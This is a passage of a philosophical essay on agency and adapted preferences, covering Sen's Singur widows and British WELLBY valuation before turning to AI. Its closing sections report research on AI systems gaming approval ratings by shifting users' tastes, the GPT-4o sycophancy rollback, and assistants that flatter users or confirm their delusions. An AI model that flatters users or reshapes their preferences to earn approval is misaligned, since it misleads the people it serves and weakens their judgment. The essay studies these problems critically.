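Agency also has a practical use that a hedonist can accept. Dissatisfied people look for what is wrong, and sometimes they find it. Greg Egan's novel *Incandescence* (2008) is partly about a species that has mostly lost this habit. These small, insect-like creatures live inside a rock that orbits a collapsed star. Their ancestors bred curiosity out of most of them, which suits life in a closed world with little to explore. They enjoy belonging to a work team and rarely wonder about anything else. Roi, who tends crops, meets Zak, an old loner who has been measuring how the weight of things changes from place to place. She joins him, and with a few others they work out the physics of their world from scratch. The rock's orbit turns out to be dangerous, and they need this physics to move the rock to a safer one.

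If nobody had been curious, they would all have died content. But Zak, Roi and their recruits were enough, so the story doesn't show that everyone needs to be curious. Suppose one person in a thousand is curious enough to spot a new danger. A settlement of 100 then has about a 90% chance of having nobody like that, while a town of 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. A large population can therefore survive with many placid members, provided people listen when somebody raises the alarm, but a neo-human alone in his compound has nobody else to rely on.

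People without desires can still notice danger. The man in the pool knew that he was drowning, and the woman on the beach felt the sun, but noticing didn't lead them to act. So an engineer who wanted to make people content and safe would have to preserve their motivation to respond to danger as well as their senses and intelligence.

If the monastery catches fire, the monk will carry out the old abbot, and he may do it better than a man in a panic. The Buddha's aching back is a smaller example of the same point. But a monk who has trained himself to accept hardship may also accept things he should question. If the rice makes everybody ill, he might put up with stomach pains for weeks before he thinks of checking the storeroom.

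Whether the argument applies to the patient depends on who is looking after him. He may starve if left alone, but with a reliable nurse he is about as safe as anyone, even though he cannot act. The argument therefore supports agency only to the extent that caretakers make mistakes or stop caring. They do both, and their mistakes are harder to find when the patient never complains.

### Who has the authority to decide?

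Even a perfect caretaker that knew which life was best might have no right to choose it for us. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it isn't the best in itself. On this argument, agency matters because it settles who may decide, even if we disagree about what makes a life good.

The monk easily passes this test. He chose his life as an adult and can leave it. In Thailand, many men become monks for a few weeks or months and then go home, and nobody regards this as a failure. A monk can still leave after thirty years, though he may well have forgotten that by then.

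The patient's condition was caused by a stroke and chosen by nobody, so it didn't override anyone's authority. The difficulty begins when a doctor offers him a drug like ropinirole, which he hasn't asked for and has nothing against. If she asks whether he would like to try it, he may well say yes, but people with this condition rely so heavily on prompting that his answer could depend a lot on how she asks.

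His earlier self is a better guide. A man who used to get up at three to work, and who loved his garden, would almost certainly have wanted the treatment, and he now has no aim that it would frustrate. Arneson, by contrast, had a husband and a vocation to lose. This reasoning doesn't work for someone who has lacked initiative since birth and has no earlier wishes to consult. Others will have to decide for her, and the argument offers little guidance on what they should choose. It does suggest keeping the decision away from anyone who gains from her passivity, such as an employer who has noticed that she does whatever he tells her.

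Someone who deliberately removes a person's desires takes authority from that person, and later contentment doesn't restore it. Dietz quotes the philosopher Connie Rosati, who thinks that what is good for a person has to suit her. After hypnosis or brain surgery she may care about new things, but Rosati would say that she "has been made to fit them". The founders of the neo-humans did this to Daniel25 before he existed. They did leave him able to walk out, which the World State's Predestinators didn't do for Epsilons, and he walked out even though it didn't make him happy.

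The case is harder when the monk uses his authority over his own mind to give that authority up. Suppose a surgeon offers him an operation that would make his calm permanent by weakening the link between what he notices and what he does. He may accept, since nobody has a better claim to decide about his mind. Ten years later he learns that the new abbot has been stealing from the villagers who feed the monastery. Before the operation he would have confronted the abbot or left, but now he goes on sweeping the yard. A monk who had reached the same calm through practice could still do either.

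## Wellbeing surveys when people have adapted to bad conditions

People can lose interest in a better life without surgery, drugs or planned conditioning. A woman who has been poor for decades may stop wanting what she can't have, because wanting it hurts and doesn't help her get it. Her preferences have adapted to her circumstances. This has become a practical problem because governments now ask people how satisfied they are with their lives and use the answers to help decide how to spend public money.

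### The fox and the widows

Much of the debate about adaptive preferences goes back to Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He may have a false belief about the grapes, in which case tasting one would make him want them again. Or his tastes may have changed, so that even ripe grapes would now be too sour for him. Many desire theorists require desires to be fully informed, but this helps only if the fox has a false belief.

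Elster thought such changes happen without the fox noticing. He contrasted them with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as a Buddhist monk does. He also suggested that if someone is free to do otherwise, a lack of options can't explain why she wants what she has. A woman who stays at home although she could easily get a job passes this test. But if the law barred her from working for thirty years and changed only last week, the old law may still be why she wants to stay at home.

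Amartya Sen used the same idea to criticise theories that measure wellbeing by pleasure or satisfied desire. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), he argues that beggars, landless labourers and downtrodden housewives may take pleasure in small mercies and suppress their suffering to keep going. He thinks it would be a serious mistake to treat their losses as small for that reason. Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) applies the point to how families divide food and work, arguing that a woman who doesn't distinguish her own interests from her family's will bargain badly for herself.

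Sen's best-known evidence comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949) reports the results. By Sen's figures, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows. For indifferent health alone, the figures were 45.6% and zero. Widows in rural Bengal usually had less food and medical care than men, so Sen didn't believe they were that much healthier. He concluded they had come to regard poor health as normal.

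Other factors may explain part of the gap. Men usually married younger women and could remarry more easily, so those who were still widowers may have been older or sicker than the widows. Relatives may also have answered for some of the women. But these factors alone are unlikely to have reduced the number of widows in indifferent health to zero.

It is less clear what had adapted, because the widows were describing their health, not what they wanted. They may have stopped hoping for better health, or stopped minding how they felt. Or they may have felt as bad as the widowers but kept the word "indifferent" for something worse. The difference matters to a hedonist, because a widow who has stopped minding suffers less, and her cheerful answer is accurate about that. But if she minds as much as ever and only uses the word differently, her answer is misleading on any theory of wellbeing.

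### How a score becomes a policy target

Since 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) tells officials how to put a monetary value on changes in these answers. The unit is the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. HM Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

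The lower figure comes from health economics. HM Treasury values a year of life in full health at £70,158 in 2019 prices. Healthy people score about 8 for life satisfaction, and officials assume that a score of 1 is about as bad as being dead. A healthy year is therefore worth seven points, and £70,158 divided by 7 is about £10,000. The result depends a lot on the score at which life is assumed to stop being worth living. A small British study put that score at about 2, which would raise the value of a point to £11,693.

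The higher figure comes from an estimate of the effect of extra income on life satisfaction, which implies that someone on average earnings would pay about £16,000 for a point. The central value is the midpoint between the two. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* lists ease of use among the reasons for choosing a fixed price per point. Another criterion was that the method shouldn't disadvantage particular groups. A fixed price prevents analysts from valuing a rich person's point more highly because he could pay more for it, but it doesn't help people whose scores have stopped responding to their conditions.

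The government hasn't replaced the £13,000 value of a WELLBY since 2021, but officials must update it for inflation and growth in income per person. If prices had risen by 25% since 2019 and real income per person by 2%, a WELLBY would now be worth about £16,700. The February edition of HM Treasury's main manual for judging spending proposals, *The Green Book* (2026), keeps the WELLBY and refers readers to the 2021 guidance for its value. In June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she promised him a meeting with a minister but didn't announce a revision.

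The OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* mentions a 2022 government estimate that bringing the least satisfied quarter of places up to the national average would be worth between £57 billion and £92 billion. If a town's residents have got used to bad housing and poor health, they might report enough satisfaction to keep the town out of that quarter.

### Dry walls or lower expectations

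Suppose a council has 1,000 tenants who live alone in damp flats. It could repair the flats for £10,000 each, or give every tenant a £200 course on expecting less from their homes. For simplicity, assume that either option would raise each tenant's life satisfaction by one point for a year and have no other effect worth counting.

| | Repairs | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in WELLBYs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
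| Value at £13,000 each | £13 million | £13 million |
| Cost | £10 million | £0.2 million |
| Value per pound spent | £1.30 | £65 |

The two score the same, and the course is fifty times better value. The example understates the value of real repairs, which last for decades and prevent illness. But measuring over a longer period wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. If the tenants get used to dry walls after two years and their scores fall back, the analyst will stop counting a benefit even though the walls are still dry.

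The order also matters. Suppose the council runs the course first, and the tenants no longer mind the damp much. Repairing the flats would then raise their satisfaction by only 0.2 points. That is 200 WELLBYs, worth £2.6 million, so the repairs would no longer cover their cost. The tenants would also be less likely to complain, and the council might take their silence as a sign that it had made the right decision. Tenants who have adapted to the damp without a course are already in this position.

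British officials have some protection against this mistake. HM Treasury tells them to reject any option that doesn't meet a proposal's objectives, and not to judge value for money by a single number. The council would therefore reject the course at the start if its objective were dry homes, but not if its objective were to raise tenants' life satisfaction. Officials must still consider benefits that they can't put a price on, but the scores won't show that the tenants have lost something, so somebody has to notice it.

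A course in lowering expectations can be reasonable. HM Treasury cites evidence that cognitive behavioural therapy, which changes how people think about their situation, has lasting benefits for people with mild to moderate depression. Therapy may also make a tenant more willing to ring the council. If the damp can't be fixed, helping tenants mind it less may be the best anyone can do. The course is objectionable mainly because the council could repair the flats and uses the tenants' contentment as a reason not to.

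### How far people adapt

The study people most often cite as evidence that people adapt is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They asked 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22 how happy they were, on a scale from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the comparison group 3.82 and the paralysed people 2.96, which is above the middle of the scale but well below the other two groups. Nobody had measured the paralysed people's happiness before their accidents, so the study couldn't show how far it had fallen or recovered.

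Panel studies solve this by questioning the same people every year, including before anything happens to them. Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the country and the severity of the disability. It recovered little, although he followed the Germans for an average of seven years afterwards. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) also used British panel data, but estimated that people regained about half of the lost satisfaction after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one.

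Unemployment has a lasting effect too. HM Treasury uses an estimate that losing a job lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, beyond the effect of lost wages, for as long as the person is out of work. At £13,000 a point, this loss comes to £5,980 a year. Lucas and three colleagues (2004) found in a fifteen-year German panel that, on average, people didn't fully return to their old level of life satisfaction even after getting another job.

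HM Treasury also cites research suggesting that people don't get used to noise or disagreeable working conditions, perhaps because these keep drawing their attention. So the tenant with noisy neighbours probably can't rely on getting used to the music. But people do seem to adapt to many pay rises and promotions.

This evidence suggests that people can't become satisfied with just any conditions, so satisfaction surveys are still of some use. International figures suggest the same. In the *World Happiness Report 2025*, Afghans rated their lives at about 1.4 out of 10 and Finns at about 7.7. The gap would be much smaller if people fully adapted to poverty and oppression.

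But the panels can't settle Sen's question, because they follow people in rich countries who lost a job or good health and remember having it. Many of the people Sen worries about have never had anything better, like the Epsilons in *Brave New World*. A woman who has carried water since she was six has no earlier satisfaction score to show whether the work made her less satisfied.

### When the scale changes and the life doesn't

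HM Treasury assumes that moving from 3 to 4 on a wellbeing scale is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same for everyone. Comparisons over time also require each person to keep using the scale in the same way, but recent work suggests that people don't.

Suppose a tenant rates her life at 6 in 2024. The council then repairs her damp flat, and she sleeps better and stops coughing. In 2026 she again answers 6. She may have got so used to the dry flat that she feels no better than before. Or she may feel much better but now have a higher standard for what counts as an 8. If an interviewer then asks her to rate her life as it was in 2024 and she says 4, this suggests that her standard has changed, because she gave that year a 6 at the time.

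Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik used this kind of comparison in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025). Americans' average answers to happiness questions have barely risen since the 1950s, although the country has become far richer. Prati and Senik used old surveys in which people had rated both their present and past lives to estimate how far the scale had shifted. After correcting for the shift, they concluded that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s.

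The correction depends on people's memories, which Prati and Senik had themselves found unreliable. Their paper *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022) showed that happy people tend to overstate how much their lives have improved. The tenant may say 4 because she has forgotten that 2024 wasn't so bad. So the results give good reason to doubt that flat scores mean people's lives haven't improved, but they don't reliably measure the improvement.

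To avoid relying on memory, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) asked roughly 3,350 Americans to answer questions about their own lives and to rate things that should look the same to everybody. People used the scales quite differently, and correcting for this changed some of the usual findings about who is better off. This method can adjust for a respondent who never gives anything a 10. It can't show whether a Singur widow judges her own health by a different standard, because she might rate a stranger's illness exactly as a doctor would and still think hers isn't worth mentioning.

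### Asking what people can do

Sen proposes looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. An official using this approach would ask whether the tenant can keep her home dry, see a doctor and move if she wants to. Her mood may still matter, but it can't make up for being unable to see a doctor. Sen has resisted drawing up a fixed list of capabilities because he wants each society to choose and weigh them through public discussion.

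In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment, and argues that every government should secure a minimum of each. She describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no clean water and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme taught them to see their situation as something they could change, they began to demand clean water and electricity.

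The programme may well have had the opposite effect on survey scores to the council's course, making the women less satisfied, at least until the water came. If so, an analyst counting WELLBYs would have recorded a loss and might have recommended closing the programme. Yet the women gained some of the agency they needed to get the water. This is the strongest practical argument for capabilities, though much of its force depends on the women having a real chance of success, because it would be cruel to teach people to resent something that nobody will ever fix.

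Critics ask who should choose the list and how to weigh one item against another. A government choosing between a clinic and a school can't tell which to build first from a list on which both health and education are essential. Nussbaum answers the charge of bossiness by arguing that governments should provide opportunities and leave people free to ignore them. This defence works less well for children, because most governments require them to go to school.

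A cheaper remedy is to ask about more than satisfaction. Researchers on the Global Flourishing Study surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries about their health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security as well as their happiness. They plan to survey the same people every year for several years. The extra questions can reveal that a cheerful person has no friends. But the answers are still self-reports, so a Singur widow could have rated her health highly here too. In the results published in 2025, Indonesians scored highest on average and Japanese people lowest, but part of that gap may come from how people in each country use the scale.

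Adaptation has less effect on measures that don't depend on the person's own opinion. The Office for National Statistics combines survey answers with facts such as crime rates and access to nature. HM Treasury advises officials to value changes in health mainly by what people would pay to avoid an illness, instead of by changes in life satisfaction. Treatment therefore doesn't look less valuable when patients have adapted to their illness. But the people who set that value may imagine the illness to be worse than it is for those who have it.

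### Are adapted preferences mistaken?

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. A boy who is too short for professional basketball may come to love running, and it would be a mistake to tell him at forty that he doesn't really like it. Everyone's tastes in food and work depend partly on what was available. Bruckner suggests separating reasonable adaptations from bad ones by asking whether the person endorses the preference when she reflects on it.

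The runner passes the test easily, and so does someone who has accepted a disability and built a life that she values. Using the test also means treating poor people as capable of judging their own lives, which outsiders often fail to do. But a woman who has learned to expect little may also have learned to approve of expecting little, in which case her reflection can't correct the problem. Bruckner admits that some kinds of reflection aren't good enough, and that requiring complete knowledge of every alternative would be too demanding. Without a standard between these, it is hard to say whether the women in Andhra Pradesh passed the test before the programme arrived.

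*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* makes the narrower criticism that people sometimes adapt by changing the meaning of their own reasons, which is an error in reasoning. For example, a man wants a promotion because he values responsibility. After his boss passes him over, he says that he never wanted it, since real responsibility means being home for his children. He still uses the word "responsibility", but he has swapped one reason for another without admitting it. This would make his new preference suspect even if he endorses it. The criticism wouldn't apply to a woman who never wanted the promotion because nobody had told her that women could have one.

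Dale Dorsey, the philosopher who imagined the pilot with the pill, goes further than Bruckner in one respect. He argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are bad, it can't be because they are adaptive. This seems right about the tenants. Their flats would be just as damp if they had always liked damp, and an objective-list theorist can say that they lack something good without explaining where their preferences came from. A desire theorist can't ignore the origin of those preferences as easily, because she has no other obvious way to explain why the tenants' contentment isn't enough.

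Critics of Sen and Nussbaum also worry about paternalism, because an official who has decided that poor women's preferences are adaptive can ignore anything they tell him. Some of these women may have thought hard about their choices. A woman who eats last may know that she is hungry and have decided that more food isn't worth a quarrel with her mother-in-law. She would learn nothing from being told that she deserves better, but an income of her own might let her negotiate a better arrangement.

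How serious the worry is depends on what the official does next. Forcing her to leave the household would override her, but building a tap that nobody in a village has asked for overrides no one, since anyone who prefers the river can still walk there. The tap uses money that the villagers might rather spend on a road, so the official should still ask them. He can also check whether they use it. If most of them are using the tap a year later and would protest if it broke, their earlier silence was poor evidence that they didn't need it. Their new opinion will also be shaped by their circumstances, because they will have got used to the tap, but by then they will have tried both the tap and the river.

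## AI systems that raise approval by changing the people who give it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines giving a powerful machine the goal of making people happy. The machine implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, which meets the goal but horrifies the people who set it.

Ordinary software could do something similar without electrodes, much as the council could raise its tenants' satisfaction by teaching them to expect less from damp flats. Suppose a company trains a video app to get good ratings. The app can show users videos they already like, or videos that gradually change what they like. Nobody has to think of the second method, because training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high ratings, including making users easier to please.

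### A reward that changes with the person

AI researchers often describe training as a Markov decision process. In each state, the system takes an action that leads to a new state, and a reward function scores that step. The system is trained to act in the way that earns the highest total score. The reward function stays the same throughout, which amounts to assuming that people's preferences never change.

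Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. If the person scores each step by the preferences she has at the time, the total is the sum of *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*; *θₜ*) over all steps *t*, where *s* is the state and *a* the action. A system that maximises this total can raise it by better satisfying the preferences she already has, or by changing θ so that she gives higher scores.

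Suppose a woman who likes history documentaries uses the video app for 30 days. If the app keeps showing her documentaries, she rates each day at 6. It could instead spend three days getting her used to celebrity gossip, and she would rate each of those days at 2. After that she would love gossip and rate each of the remaining 27 days at 9. By her original tastes, those 27 days would be worth 1 each.

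| | Serve her current tastes | Shift her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 3 | 6 a day | 2 a day |
| Days 4 to 30 | 6 a day | 9 a day |
| Total by the tastes she has each day | 180 | 249 |
| Total by her original tastes | 180 | 33 |

An app that maximises her daily ratings will shift her tastes. After *n* days, the documentaries have earned a total of 6*n* and the shift has earned 6 + 9(*n* − 3), so the totals are equal on day 7 and the shift is ahead after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases where there are two possible sets of preferences and the change can't be reversed. If the person's average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change, because enough good days outweigh the lower ratings of the first few.

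Planning only six days ahead or fewer would stop the app from changing her tastes, but it would not prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but makes people distrust the recommendations later, so a system would avoid it only if it planned far enough ahead to account for that distrust. Carroll and colleagues mention that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

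We also can't tell from the numbers whether the shift is bad. The same numbers would fit the girl who wanted to play football and grew to love the violin. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the mathematics in their own examples can also describe influence that most people would welcome.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it acts according to people's preferences. They illustrate the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. It isn't clear which request the assistant should obey. An assistant that had learned to maximise her future satisfaction might avoid the conflict by soothing her worries about her health. She would then eat badly, feel fine about it, and approve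 of the assistant.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose preferences do the scoring.

| Definition | How it scores what the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences the person has at each moment | Rewards the shift to gossip |
| Final reward | By her preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objection |
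| Initial reward | By her preferences at the start | Holds her to them after she has changed her mind |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her to form better ones |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her current preferences, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave it little to do |
| Myopic reward | By her reaction to the next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less useful |
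| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Allows only plans that every version of her rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

Final reward favours the gossip plan even more than real-time reward does. The 27 later days alone are worth 243 by her final tastes, and her low ratings on the first three days no longer count. Initial reward gives the answer most people would want here, 180 against 33. But Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which initial reward gives a very bad result. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate being one. A system that scores everything by his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one for as long as it can.

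Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, gives every version of the person a veto. They test it on Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him certain material. The original Bob wants never to see it. The converted Bob would want the system always to show it to him, even if he later stopped believing it. The two can't agree on any plan that beats doing nothing, so the system does nothing. That seems right for Bob, but a language tutor that refused to act whenever some possible version of a pupil objected would teach little.

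Each definition fails in a small invented case, so none is safe everywhere, though each may still be useful in some settings. Initial reward, for example, is probably fine for a spam filter. Carroll and colleagues admit that people help each other acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count. But a friend who helps Alice can take into account that she asked for her later requests to be refused. The model has no direct way to record this meta-preference, which can affect the score only if it is reflected in how she rates particular actions.

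Existing products resemble some of the riskier rows. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems that maximise clicks over time to real-time reward. Companies usually train chatbots partly on people's comparisons of finished answers. This is closer to final reward, because an answer gets credit for having persuaded the person who rates it. It may do so by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out an awkward fact.

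### Losing agency to a system that does what you want

All eight definitions concern which preferences a system should satisfy. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that people can lose agency even if a system satisfies the right preferences, tells the truth, forces nobody and does what its users intend. Someone who acts on such a system's recommendations may consider fewer and fewer alternatives, until one option is always the obvious choice. A person who considers fewer options is also easier to satisfy, so Mitelut and colleagues think that these systems will tend to reduce agency "by design rather than accident".

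They add that people might not notice, because feeling in control is a poor guide to being in control. In their simulations, a system that could affect people's values changed their goals drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. But simulated people can't get bored with the system or ask someone else's opinion, so the results show that small influences can add up, but not how often they do.

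Suppose a woman asks an assistant to manage her money, and it does exactly what she would want. Ten years later she can no longer make sense of a bank statement. Mitelut and colleagues argue that agency has to be a separate goal from serving people's preferences. If she wanted to stay capable of managing her own affairs, one could object that the assistant didn't serve her preferences. They anticipate this objection and answer that what people intend is itself open to influence. Their answer is persuasive if the assistant made her stop caring about the skill, but less so if she always found money tedious and was delighted to hand it over. A desire theorist would see no loss in that case, and many people would think it patronising to make her keep practising.

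So serving people's intentions probably doesn't have to reduce their agency overall, since the woman may use the time she saves to run for the town council. It is much easier to accept the weaker claim that satisfying people's preferences doesn't guarantee that they keep their agency. In *With Folded Hands*, the girl gave up the violin even though no one forbade her to play.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

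AI researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the new version endorsed harmful and delusional statements, and OpenAI withdrew it four days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

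In a longer explanation published on 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A blog post by Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's early view that the changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together.

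Approval was also part of why nobody stopped the release. The company's own tests generally looked good, and the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. The company therefore couldn't detect the problem from user ratings, which had helped to cause it.

OpenAI's explanation is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery, because the company ran the training and had little reason to invent an embarrassing account. It isn't evidence that the model changed anybody's tastes. People already enjoyed hearing that they were right, and the update gave them more of it. Many also disliked the result, and OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up, though four days may have been too short for them to get used to it.

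### Advice from an assistant that takes your side

An assistant that pleases people can change what they think even if it doesn't change what they want. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on this with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* under the same title in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

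The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average, which seems to mean percentage points, or a rate of about 87%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. One user asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a model replied that this seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

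These comparisons make people look somewhat franker than they usually are, because the human advisers were newspaper columnists and popular Reddit commenters. The best friend of the person asking for advice might well have taken his side too. Stanford's article says that models endorsed harmful behaviour 47% of the time, but that percentage covers only replies that clearly took a position. For the median model, 1,432 of 6,560 replies did, so the models explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the harmful actions, which is still a lot when those actions include things like forging a supervisor's signature.

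In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had set up either to take their side or to disapprove. Afterwards people rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table gives the average difference the supportive replies made.

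| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Half of the people who got the supportive replies apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, compared with 75% of those who got criticism. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to how much the reply influenced their judgment of the quarrel or their messages.

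They nevertheless preferred the supportive assistant and trusted it more. In the live chats, they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back to it with similar questions. Stanford reports that people found the two kinds of assistant equally objective. This matters because people usually ask for advice to get an outside view, and users of the supportive assistant thought they had got one.

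In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive assistant only with a critical one, because they had found that people often took neutral replies as support. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical assistant making people doubt themselves. In the imagined quarrels that doubt would be an improvement, because the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right, and some who became readier to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

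"Dependence", in the title, is also a strong word for what people said, after one conversation, about coming back. A hedonist might count how much better the support made people feel, but she would also have to count the effects on the other person in the quarrel, who was less likely to get an apology, and whatever happened between the two of them the following week.

### How users rate conversations that weaken their judgment

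Experiments can show cause and effect, but not how people use assistants at home. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. To protect privacy, the researchers had other copies of Claude read and classify the conversations.

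Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered if her beliefs about a situation are false, if her value judgments aren't really her own, or if her actions don't fit her values. By this standard, someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without being disempowered. The same may be true of the woman who can't read her bank statement. Since a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, as none, mild, moderate or severe.

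Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude told them that trivial events confirmed it. Others asked it to judge whether a partner was toxic, or had it write every message in a courtship and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

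To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk was of false beliefs, borrowed value judgments or delegated actions.

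The ratings look different for conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened already. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, but users who had acted against their own values gave far fewer, and some said of messages they had sent that "it wasn't me". The low ratings in the second group are partly a result of the method, because the classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. The difference therefore does not by itself show that approval falls once people notice the harm.

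The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated franker answers. Sharma and colleagues say that users may simply have a strong desire to defer to someone. Deferring can be sensible, since a man who panics whenever he has to write to his landlord may be better off with a finished letter than with questions about what he values.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training would make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to select the best. A preference model predicts which answers people will like, and companies use it to train assistants. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers chosen at random, whereas selecting by raw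 thumbs-up ratings might have made disempowering answers more common.

These figures are approximate. The classifier came within one level of a human judge more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so it could still have called many mild cases moderate. The study covers only one company's assistant and treats each conversation separately, so it can't track a user from month to month.

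### Have users started to want something different?

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, rising sharply around June. This is consistent with assistants gradually teaching people to want agreement and instructions, but Sharma and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because new models came out at about the same time, users may have become more open about their troubles, and different people may have been giving the ratings.

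The last possibility can raise approval a great deal without changing anyone. Suppose an assistant starts to flatter all 100 of its users. Fifty love the flattery and rate the assistant 9, while the other fifty find it tiresome and rate the assistant 3, so the average is 6. If forty of the second group then leave, the average rises to 8. The company's figures would look as if its users had grown fonder of flattery.

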